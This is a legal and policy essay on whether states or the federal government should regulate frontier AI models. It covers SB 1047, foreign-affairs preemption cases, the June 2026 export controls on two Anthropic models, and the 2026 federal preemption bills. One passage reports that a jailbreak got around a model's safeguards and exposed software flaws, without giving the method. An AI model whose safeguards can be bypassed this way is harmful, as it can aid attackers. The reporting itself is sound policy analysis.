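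It is less clear what the task force could have done if a company had ignored it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders' warning that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", but the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It planned a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. It had 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

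Federal agencies also have knowledge that California could not reproduce. The Energy Department understands nuclear weapons, and the National Security Agency can test a model against classified methods of attack. State officials and private auditors generally cannot see this classified work. SB 1047 would have let California benefit from what federal experts published, but since 2025 the agencies have kept much of their work on frontier models confidential.

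Some of this flexibility depends little on whether the state or federal government regulates. A legislature can set the main duties in a statute and let an agency update the details, as SB 1047 did with its thresholds for computing operations and New York has done with its reporting rules. An executive program without a statute can adapt even faster, but it can be weakened just as quickly. Biden was able to require reports within 90 days, but Trump was then able to end the requirement in one day.

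State legislatures can also repeal or narrow their laws, as they did with Colorado's AI discrimination law and New York's original RAISE Act, but those changes required public votes in two chambers. Biden's reporting rules ended because the presidency changed hands, without Congress reconsidering the subject.

A short-lived federal program can still be worth more than a lasting state law. Suppose a federal program would avert $100 million of expected harm a year, with an even chance that a new president ends it after four years. A weaker state law would avert $60 million a year and last. Over eight years:

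federal program alone = (4 × $100 million) + (½ × 4 × $100 million) = $600 million

state law alone = 8 × $60 million = $480 million

federal program with the state law as a backup = $600 million + (½ × 4 × $60 million) = $720 million

The last line assumes that the state law adds nothing while the federal program is running. Even so, the state law adds $120 million of expected benefit, so it is worth having if it costs less than $15 million a year. On these figures, the federal program is the better choice if only one is possible. But California did not have to choose in 2024, because Biden's order did not prevent the state from passing its own law.

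The figures also hold only if the federal program works well while it lasts. That was uncertain even for Biden's order, which could reveal a dangerous model but not keep it off the market. It is even less certain for the accord, since the deadline for hiring its first auditors is December 31.

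## National security as a reason for federal control

OpenAI wanted federal agencies, not California, to write the rules for frontier models because it regarded the most serious dangers as matters of national security. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, made this the first objection in the August 21 letter to Wiener.

### OpenAI's argument

The letter does not set the argument out formally, but its reasoning amounts to this:

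1. The worst harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, such as attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, are national security risks.
2. Federal agencies have the expertise, the intelligence and the diplomatic role needed to manage those risks.
3. State regulators would compete with federal agencies for scarce staff and weaken the whole effort.
4. The federal government should therefore regulate frontier models, and the states should not.

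OpenAI had in mind the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, the White House science office, and the defense and intelligence agencies. It cited the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Seoul Declaration, international statements on AI that the Biden administration had joined, as evidence of the federal government's diplomatic role. It thought states could address hiring bias and deepfakes, and help build data centers and power plants.

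Wiener had already accepted OpenAI's first premise. Lofgren had charged that the bill addressed hypothetical dangers, and Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that it dealt with "severe and very tangible risks to national security and public safety". A biological attack on Los Angeles would threaten both, and would concern the county health department as much as the Pentagon. The first premise therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion only if the federal government alone should address risks to national security.

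The national security argument for federal control could mean that states lack the legal power to act, or that they would act badly. OpenAI argued only the second, writing that weapons risks are "best managed by the federal government". It did not claim that the Constitution barred California from passing the bill. Frazier (2025) did claim that the Constitution bars states from passing such laws on frontier models, and gave biological weapons as the example. He told a House subcommittee that AI had made these weapons easier to build while defenses lagged, and that preparing for them was a national endeavor that state laws must not hold up.

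### Whether states may act

The Constitution bars states from making treaties. Without Congress's consent, they also may not keep troops or warships in peacetime, or go to war unless they face invasion. These limits on states' security powers don't stop a state from requiring a company to guard against misuse of its product.

Frazier counted contagions, along with wars and economic collapse, among the crises that the founders meant the national government to handle. But a state's police power can also cover dangers that threaten the whole country. Cities and states ran quarantines before there was a Constitution, and in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak.

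Foreign-affairs preemption is a better legal argument. Under this doctrine, courts set aside state laws that interfere with the federal government's conduct of foreign relations. The Supreme Court defined the doctrine in three cases, but it required different kinds of conflict across them.

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) set the lowest bar for striking down a state law. An Oregon resident had died, leaving relatives in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners inherit only if their country gave Americans similar rights and would not confiscate the money, so state judges ended up judging communist governments. The Justice Department told the Court that the law did not unduly interfere with foreign policy. The Court struck it down anyway because it had more than an "incidental or indirect effect" abroad. The Supreme Court has never again invalidated a state law on that ground alone.

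In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), a state law conflicted with an act of Congress. Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule. Three months later, Congress passed milder sanctions, let the president tighten or lift them, and told him to work with other countries. The Court held unanimously that the Massachusetts law obstructed this plan by penalizing companies that Congress had chosen to spare.

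*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that made insurers disclose policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, many of them to people later murdered in the Holocaust. President Clinton had reached an agreement with Germany that set up a compensation fund and favored voluntary settlements. The agreement did not say that it overrode state law, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against California. It wrote that the state was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves". It also suggested that courts should consider the strength of a state's interest when deciding how clearly its law must conflict with federal policy to be overridden.

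SB 1047 would probably have survived a challenge under *Zschernig*. It named no country, treated foreign and American developers alike, and did not require judges to assess a foreign government. Its aim of protecting people from death and injury is one of the most traditional state purposes. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit applied *Zschernig* against a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide more time to sue insurers, but the judges saw that law as mainly a political statement about a foreign country's past. *Crosby* would not have helped a challenger either, because Congress had passed no frontier safety law that the bill could obstruct.

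*Garamendi* is a closer precedent. The three statements that OpenAI cited were not binding, and Wiener argued that the bill only held developers to promises they had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. That argument is incomplete, since California also shared the president's goal in *Garamendi* and lost because it made compulsory what he wanted to keep voluntary. But the voluntary approach in that case was part of an agreement with Germany, and the United States had not promised any foreign government that American AI companies would be free of state safety rules. The Court has also been reluctant to extend *Garamendi*. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it refused to let a president override Texas procedure by memorandum, even to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

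Federal opposition to state rules became much more explicit after SB 1047 failed. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the Attorney General, ties American leadership in AI to national security and quotes the president's complaint about 50 different regulatory regimes. But the policy is mainly about how companies should operate within the United States. If a president could make it grounds for foreign-affairs preemption just by mentioning global competition, most state laws on steel, energy or farming could be preempted the same way.

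*Federalism and the New National Security* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2025) examines state laws that are much more openly about foreign policy than SB 1047, including attempts to ban TikTok, bans on police use of Chinese-made drones and limits on Chinese nationals buying land. Deeks and Eichensehr think courts have good reasons to strike down at least some of these laws. But they urge judges to rule on the narrowest ground available, because states can fill gaps in federal protection and force the executive branch to explain itself. They also write that the view of foreign relations as purely federal has "never been totally accurate".

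### The comparison with nuclear power

People who want exclusive federal control of a dangerous technology have a good precedent in nuclear safety, where the states really are shut out.

Congress gave the federal government a monopoly over nuclear materials in 1946. In 1954 it let private companies build and run reactors, but only with a federal license. A 1959 amendment let states take over regulating less dangerous materials, such as those used in hospitals, by agreement with the federal commission, which kept control of reactors. California signed an agreement in 1962. The amendment also left states free to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

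The 1976 California law at issue in *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983) halted new reactors until there was a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. The law survived because California gave an economic reason for it, that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down. California would have lost if it had given radiation as its reason, because Congress had left the states no role in nuclear safety beyond what it expressly gave them.

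An AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act would have preempted SB 1047, which was openly a safety law. But Congress has not passed one. It has not created a licensing system for frontier models or a commission to run one, and it has not divided authority over them between the federal government and the states. The states lost authority over nuclear safety because Congress passed a detailed statute, not because a reactor accident would be a national disaster.

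Even the Atomic Energy Act left states some authority. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal law did not bar a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages under Oklahoma law to the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium. Congress also shared authority with states when it set up a program to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists. It expressly let states impose stricter rules unless they actually conflicted with the federal ones. The program lapsed in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew it.

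The nuclear comparison also fails when it comes to who understands the technology. The federal government built the first reactors and bombs and for years owned the nuclear material they used. Private companies, most of them in California, built the frontier models, and federal testers depend on those companies for access.

### Whether California would have acted badly

States already do much of the work of protecting people from the disasters that SB 1047 defines as critical harms. County and state health departments detect outbreaks and trace their sources. California inspectors visit refineries and chemical plants. After gunmen fired on an electrical substation near San Jose in 2013, the legislature told the state's utilities commission to write security rules for the local grid. The Office of Emergency Services, which now receives frontier developers' incident reports under SB 53, coordinates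 the state's response to earthquakes and cyberattacks.

Most of this experience is with protecting facilities or responding to disasters, which is different from judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Suppose a model gives a detailed answer about growing a dangerous virus, and a private auditor finds every sentence of it in published papers. A government weapons scientist might recognize one step as the place where past weapons programs got stuck, but could not tell the auditor so without revealing classified information. The federal government grants security clearances to some state officials who work on terrorism and cyberattacks. California could have asked for more clearances, but the federal government would have decided whether to grant them.

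California also has no control over exports, so it could not have required a license to send a model's weights to Shanghai or sanctioned a foreign buyer. But SB 1047 would have required a San Francisco developer to protect the weights from theft, which serves the same purpose.

The bill would have required less of the state than OpenAI implied. Developers would have run the tests, so the state would have needed weapons expertise mainly when it disputed a developer's assessment. The federal government was later short of staff for reasons other than competition from California. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, said in June 2026 that the Trump administration had done "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS.

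SB 1047 would have required developers to give the Attorney General their full safety protocols on request. A state office holding descriptions of every leading company's defenses would have attracted foreign spies, and California can keep such documents confidential but cannot classify them. Senator Scott Wiener therefore went too far when he said, in his office's reply on the day of OpenAI's letter, that testing for catastrophic harm "can only strengthen our national security".

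Wiener could cite two supporters with stronger national security credentials than he or OpenAI had. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the bill balanced and said that it addressed "at the state level" the most dangerous near-term risks to society and national security. Andrew Weber, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense, had been responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, subjects that OpenAI wanted to reserve for the federal government. Their endorsements show that experienced defense officials saw a state safety law as a help to federal security work, although they do not prove that California would have enforced the bill well.

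Wiener also quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, who had told *The New York Times* that technology companies in Silicon Valley could not be left to decide the fate of national security "without constraint". Her argument would support action by either the state or federal government. Even Newsom, who vetoed the bill, thought California had a role in regulating the technology's security implications.

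### The lead over China

OpenAI wrote that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China, and Frazier warned Congress in 2025 that the country might lose that advantage. Both arguments, like Lofgren and Eshoo's warning about China, are partly about how strict the rules should be, whoever writes them.

Strict rules can also protect a lead, because a developer loses its advantage if a foreign intelligence service steals its model. A rough way to compare the two effects is:

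expected lead = (1 − chance of theft) × (months ahead − months of delay)

Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are six months ahead and face a 20 percent chance of a theft that would wipe out the lead. Without a security rule, the expected lead is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 months. If a rule delays releases by half a month but cuts the chance of theft to 10 percent, the expected lead rises to 0.9 × 5.5, or about 5 months. If it cuts the chance only to 15 percent, the expected lead falls to about 4.7 months. Whether the rule helps therefore depends on how likely theft is and how much the rule would reduce it. Federal intelligence agencies know far more about that than any state does, but this is a better reason for them to advise California than for California to do nothing.

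Some of OpenAI's points about China do bear on whether the state or the federal government should decide. Kwon wrote that the balance between open and closed models is connected to export controls and investment rules, both of which are federal. He also mentioned a suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the United States share AI technology with its allies. If Washington had agreed to give Japan access to a model and California had tried to block the release as too risky, the state would have been interfering with foreign policy much as it did in *Garamendi*. A court could have exempted that release and left the rest of the bill intact.

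### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the federal government used a power over frontier models that no state has. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for something it could previously do without one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign person access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

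The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models gave no details of the danger, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans on short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no company could release a new model by that standard. But *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior administration official's view that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. *US lifts curbs on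 Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported a wider fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse such models.

On June 26, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had relented, and by July 1 the company had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

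The government used the same power less forcefully on OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. The company had not expected officials to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress.

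### An uncertain legal basis

Lutnick's letter cited two sources of authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets the department require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits well, because the regulation is about particular countries and the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern.

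Using a model also probably doesn't count as exporting it. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, but not the model's weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

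Commerce could reply that access to a model may eventually give away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. But the essay points out that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export. It concludes that the directive's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain".

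Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. The court does not appear to have ruled, and it had much less reason to do so once Anthropic's customers regained access to the models.

### Federal power without published rules

The episode supports OpenAI's second premise. The federal government could stop foreign access to two models within hours, based on information it did not have to share. California could not have acted that fast under SB 1047, and it could have done little about a user in Moscow. But this federal power does not require states to refrain from regulating frontier AI. SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when Lutnick's letter arrived, and a company can publish a safety framework under state law while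 obeying a federal order.

Federal power to regulate open-weight models is less certain. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate them. According to Allen, the review framework that the administration finished in August covers models whose developers keep their code private.

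It is hard to reconstruct how officials reached their decision about Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said CAISI had assessed the risk and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

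Commerce has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the letters are a poor substitute for safety regulation because each one "leaves industry and the American public in the dark" about the threat. There are good reasons to keep the details of a security flaw secret until someone fixes it, but they do not justify keeping the standard secret, since a developer has to know what counts as too dangerous before it can comply.

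In 2024 OpenAI told Wiener that federal policies could provide "clarity and certainty" for AI companies. Two years later it wrote that government approval of its customers should not become "the long-term default", because the requirement kept the best tools from cybersecurity defenders and others. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts. Only Congress could provide what the two companies were asking for.

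The secrecy makes it harder for states to fit their laws around federal policy. Josh Becker, a California state senator who has written AI legislation, filed a declaration supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the unpublished framework. In October Conner noted that it was also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. Anthropic had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If the framework now forbids such cooperation, a state that asked developers to have foreign experts test their models could contradict federal policy without knowing it.

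## How federal law could displace state law

A published federal standard like the one OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in 2026 would probably include a preemption clause, which specifies the state laws that federal law overrides. Members of Congress and the White House have proposed several versions since May 2025, but Congress had not enacted any of them by early December 2026.

### What a preemption clause has to settle

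SB 1047 would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor annually, and Illinois will require the same from 2028. A federal law could displace such a requirement, depending on how Congress words the law's preemption clause.

If Congress required an audit every two years as a floor, the state could still require one every year. If Congress made that requirement a ceiling, the state's rule would not apply and developers would need only the federal audit. Congress could also set a ceiling without requiring any audit, and then developers would not need one.

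Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Clean Air Act as a good example of a floor, because states may set stricter standards than the federal ones. That is true for factories and power plants, but for new cars the Act sets a ceiling for every state except California.

A federal clause displacing state law can be permanent or temporary. The Center for American Progress distinguishes preemption from a moratorium, which pauses state authority for a fixed period and needs no federal standard to replace the state's. Preemption can also end, since a preempted law usually stays on the books and the state can enforce it again if Congress repeals the federal law. For SB 1047's audit requirement, this distinction matters less than how long the state must wait and whether federal law requires developers to be audited in the meantime.

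The clause must also specify which activities it covers. SB 1047's auditor would have checked how a developer secured and tested a model before release and whether the developer reported incidents afterward. A clause that covered only model development would end the checks on security and testing but might leave the check on incident reporting in place. One that covered only the use of AI would probably leave the whole audit in place.

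Most proposals exempt laws of general applicability, which apply to everyone and not just AI companies. The exemption would not cover an audit duty written for frontier developers. But it would preserve ordinary negligence law, so a person harmed by a model could still argue in court that a careful company would have hired an auditor.

| Design of the federal law | State's yearly audit duty | What the developer still owes |
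|---|---|---|
| Floor, with a federal audit every two years | Survives | An audit every year |
| Ceiling, with a federal audit every two years | Falls | An audit every two years |
| Ceiling, with no federal audit | Falls | No audit |
| Ten-year moratorium | Unenforceable for ten years | No audit until the moratorium ends |
| Ceiling on model development only | Falls for work before release | Perhaps an audit of conduct after release |
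| Loss of federal money for states with strict laws | Survives if the state accepts the loss | Depends on the state |

The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress has usually preempted state technology laws to stop conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to restrain a state that was imposing its preferences on the others, or to use federal expertise, especially on national security. Opponents of SB 1047 gave all three reasons. Carnegie also found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement, but Congress's first attempt to preempt state AI laws included no replacement.

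### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the clause would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, while exempting laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

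No state had a frontier AI safety law yet, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were before their legislatures. If either had passed with a yearly audit requirement, the state could not have enforced that requirement until 2035, and the federal bill contained no requirement to replace it.

A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but its provisions must affect federal spending or revenue, which a ban on state laws alone does not. Senate Republicans therefore tied the pause on state laws to federal broadband money. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compared the House's direct prohibition with the Senate's funding condition and concluded that both put state laws at risk in five areas, including children's online safety and the government's own use of AI (ARI, 2025).

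The clause's breadth helped defeat it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the clause he had championed. The vote is good evidence that the Senate would not accept a moratorium on nearly all state AI laws with nothing in return, but weak evidence about whether it would accept a narrower clause with federal duties attached.

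### The defense bill and the executive order

That November, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption in the defense bill, with Trump's support. The defense bill is attractive for adding other measures because Congress passes one every year. But unlike the budget bill, it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from Democrats. Negotiators left preemption out of the final text in December, and neither chamber voted on it.

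Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, to pressure the states. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list could lose their share of the money left over from a $42 billion broadband program. The order also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

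The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards. The White House science office was to recommend a preemption law to Congress, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026).

None of this would have canceled a state's audit requirement. For that, the administration needed a judge to strike it down, the state to drop it in exchange for federal money, or Congress to pass a law overriding it. Despite the threat, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the next year.

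### Why a president cannot preempt state law alone

The Constitution makes itself, federal laws and treaties supreme over state law. A president's instructions to federal agencies are none of these. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

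Federal regulations can sometimes preempt state law, as the airbag rules did in *Geier*, but only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules, reasoning that the agency could not bar state rules on a service it had just disclaimed the authority to regulate. No statute gives the FCC authority over the safety of AI models, so an FCC order ending Illinois's audits would be at least as vulnerable.

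Conditions on federal money are a more promising tool, but that power also belongs to Congress. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of a state's highway money if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Such conditions must be clear, must relate to the purpose of the spending, and must not put so much money at stake that the state has no real choice. An agency can add a condition only if Congress has authorized it, and auditing a frontier model seems to have little to do with laying broadband cable. State attorneys general opposed both the order and preemption by the FCC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

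A threat to withhold money can still influence a state before any court rules on it. Even a governor who doubts that the condition is legal may drop a minor AI bill rather than spend two years suing for broadband funds.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that combined preemption with binding federal duties. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan, who had favored stricter oversight of AI, accepted preemption in exchange for it.

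*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have barred states for three years from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant a developer's work before release, including training, testing and deciding whether a model was safe enough to deploy. States could have kept laws on what happened after release, along with laws of general applicability.

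In return, large frontier developers would have had to meet federal requirements modeled closely on SB 53. They would also have had to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that.

If Congress had enacted the draft on January 1, 2027, Illinois could not have required its first audit in 2028. Developers would have gone through four rounds of federal audits before the audit duty and the preemption clause both expired on January 1, 2030, compared with two under Illinois law in the same period. The change would have been less favorable for a state already requiring audits. If SB 1047 had been in force, its yearly audits would have ended on the day of enactment, up to a year before federal audits had to start.

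California would have lost the power to write the rule, but it and other states could still have helped enforce it. A state attorney general could have signed up to receive the audit reports and sue developers under federal law for up to $1 million per violation per day, but would have had to wait if the US Attorney General was already suing over the same violation.

Trahan's office described the three state frontier laws as "federalized" and California's training-data law, AB 2013, as preempted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not make this distinction.

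Bullock expected the clause to reach further than that. No existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", but he thought courts would probably look at what a state law did rather than how the state had worded it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Congress had barred states from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses.

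California could not have avoided the clause by careful drafting if courts followed *Harris*. Under *Ross*, the state could probably have made release to Californians conditional on how a model was trained, but only because Congress had not acted. Under the draft, a court could have treated the same condition as an order about training and struck it down.

### Whether the exchange was fair

Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

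The draft met Steinhauser's standard on audits, since no state requires more than one audit a year. It did worse on incident reports. FPF notes that the draft used California's 15-day deadline and, by barring stricter state deadlines, would have weakened the 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois.

Bullock thought the federal version of the audit could also work better. Illinois's act does not let the state write detailed rules for auditors, whom the developers choose and pay, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. Under the draft, CAISI could have written rules on conflicts of interest and revoked an auditor's license. CAISI would also have had $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. But Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor concluded that a developer's precautions were inadequate,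 since the penalties mostly covered failures to hire an auditor or cooperate with one.

Bullock still judged the draft harmful on balance, mainly because of the state laws it would have prevented. States have passed frontier laws much more easily than Congress has, and he expected stronger ones as models became more dangerous. A three-year ban would have blocked those laws from 2027 through 2029. This is a good argument against a broad ceiling, but a weaker one against preempting only the subjects the federal law covers. Bullock called that kind of one-for-one trade "a very reasonable compromise".

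### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would prohibit states from imposing new duties on developers for independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) mentions no expiry date, so this limit on states would be narrower than the earlier one but apparently permanent.

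Illinois's audit falls within those three areas. An annual federal audit would replace it for developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. Those that had spent $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also need a licensed outside body to continuously assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

The word "new" in the summary is hard to reconcile with the summary's description of the clause as aimed at the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. If the bill's text is no clearer, a court might have to decide whether "new" covers an audit duty that Illinois enacted in 2026 but that starts in 2028.

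SB 1047's most contested provision, its ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, might have survived federal preemption more easily than its audit requirement. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would not obviously cover the ban, which is not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. The June draft would have covered it, because its definition of development included deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A developer could still argue that a state ban obstructed the federal system, since the new bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could challenge an order at a hearing and then in court.

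The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That would limit ad hoc restrictions like those that took two Anthropic models offline in June.

In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called the revision "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, also supported it but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The new bill gives Commerce 180 days to write rules for the licensed outside assessors, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If the state's audit requirement ended at once and Commerce took two years, developers might be subject to neither the state's audit nor a working federal one. The June draft had the same timing problem.

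### The other 2026 proposals

In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on the most advanced developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. SB 1047 also centered on a duty of care and a power to stop releases, but under that bill a judge would have had to order the halt. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. Their draft would also override state AI laws, so whether the state audit survives depends on wording that the public has not seen.

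Anthropic had its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require outside evaluators to be licensed, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

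| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcement | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, audits every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day; federal and participating state attorneys general | No laws specifically regulating model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July | Similar, with yearly audits and continuous outside assessment of the largest developers | The same fines; emergency orders, with up to $10 million a day for violations | No new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |
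| Senate draft, September | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Government could block a release, subject to court challenge | Would override state AI laws; exact scope unpublished |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Outside evaluation, with no license for evaluators | Government could block a model after proving imminent catastrophic risk in court | Would override some state laws; wording under revision |

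House plans that emerged in late November would leave stronger state laws in force, so Illinois could keep its audit requirement regardless of the federal requirements.

### Where the bills stand after the midterms

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none had reached the House floor. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation scheduled to take place before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Bills that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

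Preemption has divided Republicans as well as Democrats. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The administration supports preemption, but Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. These objections made it hard to win either side's support for the exchange at the center of the June draft.

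Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Republicans will no longer decide which bills reach the floor, so a bill that preempts state law but imposes few federal duties has much less chance of passing. But if a bill puts heavy duties on developers and leaves the states free to add more, Trump can veto it, and Senate Republicans can block it by denying it 60 votes. A law in the next two years would probably need both binding duties and some preemption, so the main dispute is likely to remain how far federal law should limit state rules.

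### What the fights reveal about the positions of 2024

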